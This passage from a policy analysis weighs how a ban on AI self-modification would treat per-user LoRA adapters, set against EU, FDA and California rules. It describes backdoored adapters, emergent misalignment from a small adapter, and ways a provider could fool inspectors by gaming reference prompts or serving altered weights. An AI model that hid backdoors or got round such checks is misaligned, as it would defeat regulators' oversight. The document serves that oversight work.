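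Sharing adapters between users could also spread bad behavior. The system matches people by similarity, so an adapter trained on one reckless investor's conversations would probably go to other people who talk a lot about investing. If the bad behavior appears only on questions about money, those users are the most likely to encounter it. Li and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Training the next base on adapted answers

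A provider can also pass on what adapters have learned without combining their weights, by collecting good answers from adapted assistants and training its next base model on them. Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* suggests that future systems could distill successful groups of adapters (train a new model on their outputs) or feed their lessons back into the shared base, but Mind Lab didn't try this.

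In the running example, the assistant's training texts total 100 billion tokens a night, at 10,000 tokens per user. If even a small fraction of that text were used to train the next base model, habits that began in private adapters could spread to all users, and deleting the adapters would no longer remove those habits.

Pooling this much text would probably dilute one user's peculiarities but preserve tendencies that many adapters share. Flattery is a plausible example, since millions of people might separately reward it. The provider can still filter the answers and test the new base before release, as it would any other model. This route is therefore easier to supervise than ten million nightly updates, as long as someone checks for habits the adapters may have introduced.

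### Voting among adapters

Combining many adapters can also make a system more capable without further training. Mind Lab trained about 200 LoRA adapters on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same math problems. The adapters differed only in the order of the training data and in which parts were masked during training. Mind Lab then gave groups of adapted models problems from AIME24, a high school math competition, and took each group's most common answer.

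| Adapters voting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% |
| 10 | 42.7% |
| 100 | 46.3% |
| 198 | 48.7% |

The base weights were identical throughout, and testing each adapter separately would not have revealed the 12-point gain. Some of the gain comes from asking more than once, but repeated answers from one adapted model peaked at 43.8%. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, asking again mostly adds votes for the same mistake. The most common mistakes differ partly between adapters, so the wrong answers split the vote and the right one can win.

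Mind Lab fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.386 + 0.0172 \ln k$$

for $k$ adapters, which means that doubling the number of adapters adds about 1.2 percentage points. For ten million adapters, the formula gives 66%, but there is little reason to trust it so far beyond the 200 that Mind Lab tested. Even within that range, the evidence is limited. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the lead of 4.9 points over repeated sampling is worth about one and a half problems. Random groups of 198 out of 200 adapters are also nearly identical, so repeating the draw says little about how a different set of adapters would do.

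The experiment also didn't use personal adapters. Adapters trained on people's emails would differ more from each other, but those differences might not help with math. Still, the experiment shows that a group of adapters can exceed a limit set on each adapter's capability.

Adapters can also change how a group of agents behaves in ways unrelated to accuracy. In another experiment, Mind Lab simulated a social network with up to 512 agents, each with a rank-4 adapter trained on 80 tweets from one real user. At the largest size, these agents wrote 306 original posts, while agents that shared one unadapted model wrote none. They also formed about 1.5 times as many distinct communities. Mind Lab ran each setting only once. A regulator who tested the agents individually could not have seen such effects.

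### Adapters written by another network

Some systems can produce an adapter for a task without gradient training for that task. *PRISP* (2026) explains that Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system, does this with a hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns a written description of the task into the matrices $A$ and $B$.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) did the same for documents. Its hypernetwork produces an adapter from the frozen base model's internal states as the model processes a document. The developers trained the hypernetwork on many documents so that the adapted model, without the document in its context, would answer questions as the base model does with the document. The slow gradient training happens only once, when the developers build the hypernetwork.

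After that, making an adapter takes less than a second. On a standard reading test, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with a generated adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did when it could read the passage. On one test with long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% of the corresponding score in 0.2 seconds, while ordinary training on 25 generated questions reached 75% and took almost eight minutes.

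The rank of a generated adapter can grow with the document. Doc-to-LoRA splits long texts into chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens, makes a rank-8 adapter for each, and joins them, so a 32,000-token document gets a rank-32 adapter. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could comply with a law capping the rank at 8. It combines the hypernetwork's intermediate results for several documents, then generates a single adapter of fixed rank from them. This worked better than averaging the finished adapters.

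Other systems generate adapters even more often. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that can produce a different adapter for every question. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to let an agent update its weights repeatedly while it works, in response to a supervisor's verbal feedback. At this pace, providers could not run a serious safety test on each adapter before using it, so they would have to test the hypernetwork on a wide range of inputs instead.

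Hypernetworks do have one advantage for oversight. As *vSFT* points out, a provider can store and edit the source text and generate the adapter only when needed. An inspector could then read the text and, if the provider had kept the hypernetwork unchanged, regenerate the adapter from it. But the text wouldn't necessarily reveal everything the adapter does.

### A model that writes its own training data

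SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), comes closer than any of these methods to what people usually mean by self-modification. The model writes the data for its own updates. Given a passage, it lists the passage's implications, and a training program fits a LoRA adapter to them. The adapted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

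The researchers also trained the model to write useful training data. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five sets of implications for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained adapters on every set, kept the set that led to the best answers for each passage, and trained the model to write similar sets. They then tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on new passages.

| Training data for the update | Correct answers without the passage |
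|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before practice | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's implications, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% |

With practice, the small model learned to write training data for itself that was about as good as data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. After training on 200 passages at once, it scored 43.8% with its own data (the SEAL method) and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's.

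In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to train itself for visual puzzles, including the learning rate and how to vary the examples. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20%. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a good training recipe could solve them. A recipe designed by people solved all eight.

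SEAL doesn't show runaway improvement. Further rounds of practice brought diminishing returns. The model could already understand the passages when they were in its prompt, so the updates mostly moved that information into the weights. The method also relies on questions with known answers to judge each update. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write those questions too, which would remove one of the remaining human contributions.

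As Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages also declined gradually, though it never collapsed. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each update for forgetting before accepting it. Forgetting currently limits how much a model can gain by accumulating such updates, so a better gate would make the assistant more reliable but would also remove that limit.

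Zweiger and colleagues also propose a dedicated model that writes training data for future base models, and they imagine models that decide to update their weights while reasoning.

### What the illustrative clause would catch

The table shows how the illustrative clause applies to these methods, with and without its exemption for tested, separately stored, single-user adapters. Except where noted, the results are for changes that software makes without human approval.

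| What the provider does | "System" means the base only | "System" means everything that runs | Everything that runs, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly merges adapters into the base it serves | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keeps updating one user's adapter | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if it tests each version |
| Adds a new frozen adapter to one user's stack every night | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed if it tests each addition |
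| Blends other users' adapters into a separate one for a new user | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed if it tests the blend |
| Trains a new base on adapted answers, with human approval | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Takes a vote among adapters it trained before release | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Generates an adapter from a document | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed if it can test the adapter in time |
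| Trains one user's separate adapter on data the model wrote | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if it tests each version |

It is unclear whether the ban covers the stack, because the provider can argue that the stack only adds parameters and never changes an existing one. A court might reject this argument, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by writing "added or changed".

The exemption is too permissive about blended adapters. It restricts who may use an adapter but not whose data went into it, so a blend of strangers' adapters qualifies as long as only one person loads it. It also permits SEAL-style updates because it doesn't restrict who writes the training data. The one-user condition does prevent a provider from combining the votes of 198 users' personal adapters to answer someone else's question.

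No reading of the clause covers a vote among fixed adapters, because voting changes no parameters, even though it makes the system more capable. A capability-based ban could cover it, but only if the regulator tests the adapters as a group. The clause also doesn't stop a new base model from inheriting the adapters' habits, because people approve the model's release. The regulator's best chance to find those habits is to test the new base model before it reaches all ten million users.

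## How existing rules decide when a changed model counts as new

Regulators already have to decide when a changed AI model needs new paperwork, new tests or a new approval. Nobody wrote these rules with self-modification in mind, and they mostly determine who has which duties, not whether a company may change its model. But applying them to the ten million nightly adapters shows which criteria could be used in a ban. Some rules depend on how much computation a change took, some on whether the developer described it in advance, and some on how it affects the system's safety or purpose.

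### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, but doesn't specify when a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the company as a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale danger of the kind that the most advanced models pose). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

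The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Its online FAQ gives the same fraction.

Suppose the company behind the assistant built it on another firm's 70-billion-parameter model, which took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After 100 nights, one user's adapter has trained on a million tokens, which takes

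$$4 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{6} = 2.8 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about one twelve-millionth of the threshold. To cross it, a single adapter would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly half as many as the base model saw. At 10,000 tokens a night, that would take more than three million years.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and even then their duties cover only the modification. They have to document what they changed, summarize the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model carries systemic risk, they also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. Meeting the criterion doesn't make the modification illegal.

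### Ten million adapters or one modification

Together, the ten million adapters use 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 nights, or 84% of the threshold, and they pass it on the 120th night. Whether the company crosses the threshold therefore depends on whether the adapters count as ten million small modifications or one large one.

The Commission's section on modifiers gives no rule for adding up separate modifications of the same model. The wording favors the company, since it compares the compute used for "the modification" with that of the original, and each adapter produces its own modified model. An annex on counting compute also supports the company's position. When a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to train all of the combined weights counts toward the result. This implies that adapters count together once somebody combines them, but probably not while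 they stay separate. If a new user's adapter blends two strangers' adapters, the compute for both counts toward it, though the total is still tiny. The whole 2.8 × 10²⁴ would count toward a single model if the company merged all ten million adapters into it.

Counting each user's adapter separately seems the better reading of the annex. Its general rule is that developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and one user's adapter contributes nothing to the assistant another user uses. A regulator could still argue that the modification is the whole training program, since one company runs it on one schedule for one product.

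If regulators did add the adapters' training compute together, the total would depend on how they estimated it. The annex suggests multiplying parameters by tokens by 6, which suits full training, but adapter training takes a multiplier of 4. The Commission also has a lower fallback threshold for companies that don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. This threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP if the original model doesn't carry systemic risk.

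| What regulators count after 100 nights | Compute (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's adapter | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.000008% |
| All adapters, with a factor of 4 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 84% |
| All adapters, with a factor of 6 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 126% |
| All adapters, with the lower fallback threshold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 8,400% |

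In the last case, the company would become a provider on the second night. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, a margin larger than the gap between 84% and 100%.

The Commission's 2025 consultation included a test that the final section on modifiers omits. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, explain that a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute and the original model's together first crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. They welcomed the test because it would stop companies from dividing a large training effort among several firms. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company's modification took 2.8 × 10²⁴. The modifier would have become a provider under the proposed test, because the total is 1.18 × 10²⁵, but it doesn't under the final rule, because its compute is just under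 a third of the base model's.

### Small training runs with large effects

The Commission expects a modification that takes a third of the original compute to change a model significantly. That is plausible, but the rule works only if most smaller modifications are insignificant, and experiments on emergent misalignment contradict this. Rao and colleagues misaligned Qwen2.5-14B by training an adapter on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. If the examples average 150 tokens, one pass takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The base model was trained on roughly 18 trillion tokens, so its threshold would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or ten million times as much.

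Hacker and Holweg make the same objection, also citing emergent misalignment. They count LoRA as fine-tuning, which they rank as a deeper change than prompts or document search. They also reject the idea that training on a small dataset is insubstantial by default. They consider requiring every company to prove that its fine-tuning left the model's risks unchanged, but think this would overburden small firms.

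They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The scan would also cover changes that need no training. For example, connecting a search tool to an ordinary company archive would raise no concern, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might.

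The hard part with the assistant is knowing what to scan. Hacker and Holweg's examples involve one company and one dataset that someone can inspect. The assistant has ten million datasets of private conversations that change every day. A scan of the general method would probably find that it can amplify whatever a user rewards, but it would not identify which users reward reckless investment tips.

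### When the original provider trains the adapters

The one-third rule doesn't apply if the company that trained the base also trains the adapters. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, before and after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that the compute threshold applies only to other companies. The original provider could use ten times the base model's compute to train adapters without creating a new model.

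The European Commission says that providers often make small changes after release and sell heavily retrained versions under new names, and that it is currently hard to tell which changes matter. It therefore treats all these versions as one model "for now", to give companies legal certainty.

Since a model with an adapter still counts as the same model, the provider's duties continue. It has to keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model carries systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. These duties cover an adapter trained in the model's third year, even if training it took negligible compute. Under a ban on changing a released model, by contrast, a provider would want regulators to treat each adapter as a separate new product, so the same company could have good reasons to argue for opposite definitions under the two laws.

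Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Under the broad definition, a heavily changed version released today may also qualify for the later deadline if it comes from the same pretraining run as one of those models.

It can also be unclear who made a change. A startup might send a customer's documents to the base model's provider, which trains an adapter on its own servers and keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control of the weights an important factor. The provider might therefore be responsible for an adapter whose training data the startup chose.

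### Planned changes in high-risk systems

The AI Act has a different test for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Before releasing one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's safety requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

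For a system that continues to learn, the Act explicitly excludes changes to the system and its performance from substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider also has to document how the system will keep complying as it changes.

The assistant could become a high-risk system fairly easily. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its intended purpose, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A provider that didn't want a conformity assessment would have to exclude hiring and similar uses.

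Suppose the provider wants hiring managers as customers and lets them rank applicants with the assistant. It could describe the nightly training in the first assessment, along with the data, the tests and the range of acceptable performance. Learning how a manager likes summaries would then be a planned change to the adapter. If the adapter began to rank women lower, the exemption shouldn't cover that change, because the provider planned the training but not this effect on performance.

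This loop is particularly risky because the assistant's ranking influences whom the manager picks, and the next night's adapter learns from those picks. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these rules. Mayer Brown reports that they will apply to hiring and other listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to safety components in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Systems already in service by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward. A provider could launch its hiring assistant in November 2027, update the adapters every night for years, and argue that the design never changed. The argument has some merit, because the architecture, purpose and training method would stay the same. If it succeeded, most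 such systems would not be subject to the high-risk rules.

### Medical devices that change after approval

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving planned changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another submission, but other significant changes still need one.

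Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, a plan should contain:

- a description of each planned modification, specific enough for the manufacturer to test it;
- a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update;
- an assessment of each modification's benefits and risks, how the modifications affect one another, and what they do in combination.

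The guidance allows for versions that differ between patients or sites. The manufacturer has to specify whether a change will be the same on all devices or adapted to a particular hospital or patient, and whether software will make the change automatically. In principle, a plan could therefore cover a separate adapter for each patient, retrained automatically every night.

Suppose the assistant's provider sells a medical version that warns people with diabetes of dangerously low blood sugar. The FDA authorizes a version that catches 95% of these episodes. Under the plan, software retrains each patient's adapter every night, and a new adapter replaces the old one only if it does at least as well on past readings kept out of training.

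The difficulty is that one patient may have only ten such episodes on record. An adapter that catches just 74% of episodes still has a 5% chance of catching all ten:

$$0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$$

With ten million patients, many unsafe adapters would get perfect scores. The manufacturer could get much better evidence by testing the training method on thousands of patients, but this would measure the method's average performance and could miss the few people for whom it fails. So although the FDA accepts local versions in principle, it might not accept this plan.

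Congress also prevented planned changes from gradually shifting the standard for new devices. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorized, not a version changed under the plan.

### Frontier-model laws in the United States

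California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The assistant's base model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. If regulators added the compute used to train every adapter, the total would cross the threshold after almost nine years of nightly training.

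If the base were a frontier model, its developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. Such a developer could write a criterion that excludes all personal adapters, though the public could read and criticize it.

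A startup that trains small adapters on somebody else's frontier model would probably not be covered by California's law, because a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required compute. California is still working out how to implement the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

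Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. That was 30% of the general 10²⁶ FLOP minimum for covered models, close to the EU's later fraction. The original developer's duty of care extended to derivatives of its model, so it would still have had some responsibility for smaller changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This objection also applies to a compute threshold for adapters.

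Newer federal proposals haven't settled when a changed model counts as new. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) includes a publication duty like California's for a "new or substantially modified" frontier model. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning, and the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text in November.

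The SAFE AI Act would also let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency, so the definition of a model would affect what officials could shut down. If each adapted assistant is a model, they could order the provider to switch off one faulty adapter. If only the base is a model, they might have to choose between shutting down the service for ten million people and leaving the faulty adapter in use.

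A draft statute by policy analyst Dean W. Ball has a simpler rule: anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies the weights or other parameters" of an existing model is the developer of the fine-tuned model. The definition has no compute threshold, so the assistant's provider could become the developer of ten million models. Keeping the adapters in separate files probably wouldn't exempt the provider, because LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model.

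### Comparing compute, plans and effects

The three approaches give different answers even for simple cases.

| Change | More than a third of the original compute? | Covered by an advance plan? | Substantial effect on safety or purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's adapter learns a writing style | No | Yes, if the plan describes it and the adapter passes the tests | No |
| A tiny adapter learns from reckless advice and misaligns the model | No | No, if the tests are good enough to catch it | Yes |
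| A company retrains somebody else's model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve its Portuguese | Yes, if the base took 10²⁵ | Yes, if the plan describes it | Probably not |
| An employer starts ranking applicants with an assistant approved only for email | No | No | Yes |
| Stored text memories weaken the assistant's refusals | No | Only if the plan covers memories | Yes |

A compute threshold is easy to apply, and companies can tell in advance whether they will exceed it. This suits the Commission's aim of sparing thousands of small firms from documenting models they barely changed. But the threshold would be a poor way to identify dangerous adapters, because it misclassifies both the misaligned adapter and the Portuguese lessons.

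A test based on effects comes closest to what people care about, and it also covers changes that involve no training. Its main problem is that the provider has to test an adapter to find out whether the rules require the test. This is manageable for a hospital that updates one system a year but expensive for a service with 3.65 billion updates.

Approving a plan for changes in advance scales best, since a regulator can review one training method and one set of tests instead of every adapter. It also works whether or not the adapter counts as part of the model, because the plan can describe the adapter directly. However, the planned changes must be narrow enough to test. A medical device that detects one condition has a clear measure of success, but nobody has a comparable measure for a general assistant that writes emails, gives financial advice and helps with code.

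Frozen base weights are useful under an effects test because, as Hacker and Holweg point out, investigators who have the original model can give it the same prompt and see whether the harmful answer came from the base or from the customization. With a separate adapter, they can do this by switching the adapter off. They would still need to repeat the prompt many times, because a model's answers vary, and to restore any memories the assistant had at the time. Otherwise they might blame the adapter for something that came from a stored note.

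## Conditions under which a ban could exempt adapters

Legislators who want to ban self-modification have roughly four options for adapters. They could exempt no adapters, only small ones on an unchanged base, only those whose measured behavior stays within limits, or only those that a provider trains under a supervised process. No published proposal seems to apply any of these positions fully to adapters, though some come close, so all four are constructed here for comparison.

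### Four positions

A strict ban would cover every parameter that training changes after release and that persists between conversations. ControlAI's condition "No AIs improving AIs" comes closest to this, although whether it applies depends on who makes the improvement. The best argument for a strict ban is that tiny adapters have misaligned well-behaved models, standard safety tests missed some of the damage, and small changes add up. A rule without exceptions also has no threshold that a provider could gradually approach, and an inspector would need to find only one file trained after the release date to establish a violation. Users would keep their text memories, which people can at least read.

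A frozen-base exemption would require proof that the base is unchanged and a cap on each adapter's size. Both checks are easy to run, work the same way for a startup and a large company, and don't require anyone to read users' conversations. The cap also roughly limits how many private facts an adapter can hold. Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* compares the shared base of personal models to the 99.9% of the genome that any two people have in common, and the adapter to the rest, though it doesn't propose a legal exemption. The comparison shouldn't reassure legislators, because its point is that the small remainder is enough for the full range of human individuality.

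A behavioral exemption would permit any adapter that passes tests of the assistant's behavior. It fits the purpose of a ban better than a rule about files does, and it treats a separate adapter, a merged adapter and a stored note alike. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar method, consequence scanning, but for deciding who counts as a provider.

A process exemption would require human approval, logs, and the ability to roll back changes, and would prohibit pooling users' adapters. The best argument for it is that nobody can yet certify an adapter as harmless, so the law should at least make somebody responsible and keep mistakes reversible. The IDAIS-Beijing statement calls for human approval, Kim and Kim recommend resets, and the FDA already approves some changes in advance, but nobody has combined these into a rule for adapters.

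### What a strict ban would cost users

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) makes the fullest published case for training a model on one person. Gwern proposes a model that learns continuously from everything its user writes, imitates that person's values and preferences, and asks when it is unsure. He argues that time spent correcting today's frozen models is wasted because the corrections never reach the weights. The user can write them into a prompt instead, but each added instruction takes up context and may backfire. He also finds that putting 100,000 tokens of his own writing into the context doesn't make a chatbot write like him.

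Part of Gwern's argument is about security. His great-aunt deliberately let her voicemail fill up because she no longer trusted herself to recognize phone scams, and her daughter screened her calls. He expects most people to need similar help as AI-written scams improve. A general assistant is poorly suited to this because it will take instructions from almost any text it reads. Gwern speculates that a model trained to be one particular person would treat a malicious email as something to read, with no more reason to obey it than that person would have.

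This proposal has little evidence behind it so far. Gwern planned a first prototype, trained on his own writing, for the summer of 2026. He also thinks designers should expect to charge more than $1,000 a month at first, so the early benefits would go to a few well-paid professionals. Text memories can replace some of what a ban would take away. Gwern notes that models often use facts from fine-tuning less well than the same facts in a prompt. Under a strict ban, users would therefore probably lose less in remembered facts than in style and judgment, which are hard to write down as notes.

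A cautious exemption wouldn't give Gwern what he wants either. He expects LoRA to match full fine-tuning at first but to fall behind as one person's data grows into the billions of tokens. He would like the model to update as it reads, which leaves no time to test each version. He also wants it to be free to say whatever its user would say, however rude or heretical, so limiting how far it may depart from the base would defeat much of its purpose. An exemption could plausibly cover the assistant with ten million nightly adapters, which is a much more modest product.

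### Hashing the base

Comparing today's hash of the assistant's base file with the one from release day shows with near certainty whether the file has changed. SHA-256, a common standard, reduces the 140-gigabyte file to 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different hash.

The check doesn't establish what the server is running. A provider could keep the original file on disk for inspectors and serve a merged copy, or load the original and then change the weights in memory. Even if the provider is honest, the same hash matches for all ten million assistants, whether their adapters have learned email sign-offs or reckless financial advice. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters with backdoors, hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The attacker in that study can't alter the base, because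 anyone can check its hash, but doesn't need to, because the backdoor is in the adapter.

Gwern suggests running personal models on tamper-proof servers that support attestation, which lets users verify remotely what the machine has loaded. A regulator could use attestation to confirm that the running system consists of the registered base and the adapter that passed the tests. This would make it much harder to swap files after an inspection, but the regulator would still have to find out what the adapter does.

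Hashes can also confirm that an adapter is being used with the base it was made for. An adapter is a correction to one specific set of weights, and it may have a very different effect on another base. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked public adapters for a matching base and for a change of non-trivial size. Two of the four candidates for a Mistral model failed. One Llama adapter's configuration file named Llama 3 as its base, but its download page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, where it caused "large, noise-like behavioral change". An exemption should therefore apply to a specific pair of base and adapter, and it should lapse for all ten million adapters when the provider replaces the base.

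### Drift on a fixed set of prompts

A limit on KL divergence restricts behavior only on the tested prompts, so a behavioral exemption depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The provider could use a reference set, a fixed collection of prompts that it never trains on and runs after every update.

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) tried this on three models with about a billion parameters each: Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.2. They trained one rank-8 adapter per model on three tasks in a row (classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems), with 500 examples per task. After each task, they tested the model on all three tasks and measured how far its next-token probabilities on the reference set had moved from the base model's.

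The table gives the average accuracy on all three tasks, with the KL divergence from the base in brackets. The starting accuracies follow from the gains that Paula and colleagues report.

| Stage | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% (0) | 38% (0) | 43% (0) |
| After central bank statements | 52% (3.0) | 52% (0.5) | 54% (0.5) |
| After science questions | 44% (3.7) | 61% (0.4) | 58% (0.7) |
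| After arithmetic | 32% (8.0) | 59% (3.3) | 49% (3.8) |

After the first task, Gemma's adapter had gained 33 points on central bank statements, compared with 28 each for Qwen's and Llama's. Gemma had also drifted about six times as far from its base as the other two, and the gap in log-probability between its two most likely next tokens had shrunk by 6.5, compared with 0.2 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. After training on science questions, Gemma lost 24 of its 33 points, and someone tracking only the score on the newest task would have had no warning of this. Llama lost 2 points and Qwen lost none.

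Setting a legal limit on drift is much harder. Qwen ended with more drift than Gemma had after its first task, yet Qwen's average accuracy was 21 points above where it started. A limit of 3 would have stopped both adapters. Across 18 measurements, the correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.68, but it weakened from −0.85 to −0.29 when the models learned the tasks in reverse order. Paula and colleagues hope that drift can eventually trigger an automatic return to an earlier version, but they say it needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds.

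Some of the drift may also be harmless. The researchers trained the models to answer with a bare letter or number and measured only the next token after each prompt, so a change in answer format could account for part of the drift. The study used three public tasks and no data from real users, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for a 70-billion-parameter model.

A provider could also game a reference set. If it knows the prompts, it can add a training penalty that keeps the adapter's outputs close to the base model's on those prompts but lets them diverge on others. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

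### Testing 3,000 of ten million

Thorough tests of every adapter every night would be expensive, so a regulator might test a random sample. Suppose it tests 3,000 of the ten million adapters and none fails. If a fraction $p$ of all adapters is bad, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

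The regulator can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the 10 million adapters are bad, but that could still mean 10,000 bad adapters. Lowering this upper bound to 100 would require testing about 300,000 adapters and finding none bad. Lowering it to 10 would require testing about 2.6 million, a quarter of the total.

Sampling works well against common failures. If a flaw in the training recipe ruined 5% of adapters, even 150 random tests would almost certainly find one. Sampling works less well against rare failures, such as the adapters of a few thousand users who keep rewarding reckless advice.

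The calculation also assumes that the test catches every bad adapter it is run on. If it catches 56%, there could still be almost 18,000 bad adapters after 3,000 clean results. The limit applies only to one night's adapters, because the provider has replaced them all by the next morning.

### Audits that use the training data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that scored the risk of a fine-tune using the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. The test cases were eight attacks that ordinary content filters miss and five harmless fine-tunes. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. With only a standard benchmark of harmful requests, it caught 19.4%. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so a current one might do considerably better.

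A 1% false alarm rate is low for a company that reviews a few hundred fine-tuning jobs, but with ten million adapters it means about 100,000 false alarms a night. If 100 of the adapters were harmful, the agent would flag about 56 of them, and only one in roughly 1,800 flagged adapters would be harmful. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take about 2,100 people a full working day. The 1% is also a rough estimate because it comes from 100 audits of the five harmless fine-tunes.

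The agent's success depended heavily on reading the training data, which it used to work out what to ask the model. For a personal assistant, that data is a user's private conversations. A regulator that insisted on the most effective audits would therefore be requiring providers to let software, and sometimes people, read those conversations.

### Screening from the weights alone

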